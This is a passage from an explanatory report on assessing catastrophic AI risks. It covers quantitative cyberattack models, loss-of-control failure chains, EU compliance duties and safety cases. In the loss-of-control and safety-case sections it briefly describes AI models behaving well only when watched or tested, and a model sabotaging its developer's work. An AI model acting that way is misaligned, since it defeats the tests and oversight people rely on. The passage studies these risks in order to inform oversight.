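Chin's models don't include probabilities. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Barrett, Murray and colleagues tried to estimate probabilities for nine kinds of cyberattack. They divided each attack into steps and estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed, and how much damage they do. Human experts made some of the estimates in a Delphi survey. Language models simulating experts made others, based partly on how well AI systems do on hacking tests. The researchers then ran many thousands of computer simulations, each combining different values from the estimated ranges, to show how uncertain the result was.

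An invented example shows how the method works. Suppose criminals attack the companies that run a country's water supply.

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups able to attack | 20 | 40 |
| Attempts per group each year | 5 | 10 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of then controlling key systems | 25% | 40% |
| Chance of then doing damage before discovery | 20% | 20% |
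| Successful attacks per year | 2 | 16 |
| Average damage per success | $10 million | $15 million |
| Expected loss per year | $20 million | $240 million |

With AI, there are 40 × 10 = 400 attempts a year. Each has a 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 4 percent chance of success, which gives 16 successful attacks. None of the factors more than doubles, but the expected loss is twelve times higher. In the model, defenders could do the most good by reducing the chance of damage before discovery. Halving it to 10 percent would halve the loss.

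So far the example leaves out rare, extreme losses. Suppose that one successful attack in 1,000 spreads through the whole country and costs $100 billion. With AI, this adds 16 × 0.001 × $100 billion, or $1.6 billion a year, nearly seven times the ordinary losses. If only one in 100,000 spreads this way, it adds $16 million. Analysts can estimate the other rows from past attacks and tests, but they have no national disasters from which to estimate this probability, and most of the result may depend on it.

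Loss of control is even harder to assess. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a sequence in which six protections fail. Developers fail to give the system the right goals, tests do not reveal the problem, containment fails, governance fails, nobody intervenes in time, and society cannot recover. The paper deliberately gives no probability for the sequence. If each protection had a 1 in 10 chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance that all six would fail would be 1 in a million. But a system that behaved well whenever people were testing or watching it could defeat both the tests and any attempt to intervene. If those two protections were certain to fail, the chance would rise to 1 in 10,000.

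For now, the main use of such a risk model is to show which protections share a weakness. It may also help researchers choose what to measure, such as how often an AI system behaves differently when it appears to recognize a test, since they cannot observe how often AI destroys civilization.

### What developers must assess before release

Since August 2025, European Union law has required developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that such models could cause. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Every signatory must look for systemic risks and consider four in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.

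The developer first gathers general evidence, such as research and records of incidents, and tests the model. It then carries out risk modelling, which the code, Chin reports, defines as a structured way to specify how a model might cause the harm. Next it estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. The developer then compares the result with limits it set beforehand, leaving a margin for error. If the risk is too high, the developer must reduce it and assess it again before going ahead. It sends a report to the EU's AI Office and keeps monitoring the model after release.

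The code specifies extreme outcomes to assess, while GAO's handbook leaves that choice to the assessor. But the code allows estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", so a developer can comply without giving a probability. Developers also set their own limits. Outside evaluators normally have to take part, but there are exceptions, such as when the developer cannot find a qualified one.

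*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a Joint Research Centre study for the European Commission, found that safety benchmarks were still developing. It proposes combining them with capability tests, so that either a dangerous ability or a poor safety result could prompt closer examination. This would help identify models that are only moderately capable but behave badly.

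Definitions of catastrophe vary. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments before they release a new frontier model. The law counts an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people as catastrophic, while Chin's definition starts at several million deaths. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft in Congress, takes a model's anticipated benefits into account when defining how much mitigation is enough. This would bring regulation closer to cost-benefit analysis, which has difficulty with tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

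Governments also have a joint source of advice in the International AI Safety Report (2026), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired. Its advisers came from more than 30 countries and international organizations, and it does not endorse any particular policy. The report describes an "evidence dilemma", a version of Collingridge's control dilemma. Governments that act before there is good evidence may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins notes that the report includes scenarios and forecasts to help decision-makers understand what could happen.

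Because the evidence is weak, the International AI Safety Report recommends layering several protections rather than relying on any single one, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. It highlights searching for vulnerabilities, testing for dangerous capabilities, and reporting incidents. Incident reports are especially useful because they can show where the tests were wrong. The report also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could weaken several layers at once.

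### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began to require one for every offshore oil and gas installation after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to make the argument, and a regulator can reject it.

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument that an AI developer could make for the safety of a model. The simplest is that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe. A model that fails even the easy parts of an attack with expert help probably cannot manage the whole attack. Once a model passes those tests, the developer has to argue that safeguards would stop it, or that it can be trusted despite its abilities. The fourth argument is that other, trustworthy AI systems judge the model to be safe. The arguments get harder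 to check as models get more capable.

Anthropic published an early example in October 2025, arguing that the risk of its model Claude Opus 4 sabotaging the company's work in a way that would contribute to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not completely negligible". METR, a non-profit that tests AI, reviewed the argument and agreed with the overall conclusion but criticized parts of the reasoning. Neither organization gave a probability. Anthropic had released the model five months earlier, so this pilot assessment could not have informed the decision to release it.

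Other industries show how a safety case can fail. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found the aircraft's safety case full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". The people who wrote the case had treated it as paperwork for a conclusion they already held. An AI company about to release a profitable model could easily do the same, so there is good reason for outsiders to challenge its safety case before it decides whether to release the model.

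### Comparing the two approaches

| | Technology assessors | Risk modellers and developers |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Published research, interviews, reported incidents | Tests of models, expert estimates, past attacks |
| Extreme outcomes | Seldom traced in detail | The starting point, but often without a probability |
| Independence | No AI product to sell, but little access to private information | Developers have full access and a stake in the result |
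| Speed | Months to more than a year | Before each release at best |

Technology assessors and risk modellers need each other's evidence, because assessors have better evidence about how people use AI and modellers have better evidence about what a model can do. In the water supply example, a test could help estimate the chance that an AI-assisted attacker gets into a network, but only someone who knows the water companies could judge whether they could still pump water afterwards.

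It is hard to judge how independent these assessments are. GAO has no AI product to protect, but it depends on developers for facts that they may withhold. The developers also decide what to publish. Many risk modellers work for neither GAO nor the developers, but some belong to a community that was already worried about AI. A social scientist who has built a career on criticizing hype also has a stake in the argument. The question Bareis and colleagues ask about interests should be asked of everyone involved.

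The clearest weakness of technology assessment here is that it is slow. Bareis and colleagues published their review sixteen months after their search. GAO's figure of 30 percent for software tasks was out of date within about a year. GAO can work faster when it follows events closely, and its November 2026 study included an incident from June. Developers can test a model before anyone outside the company uses it, but competition gives them good reason to rush, and a rushed test may miss what a slower one would find.
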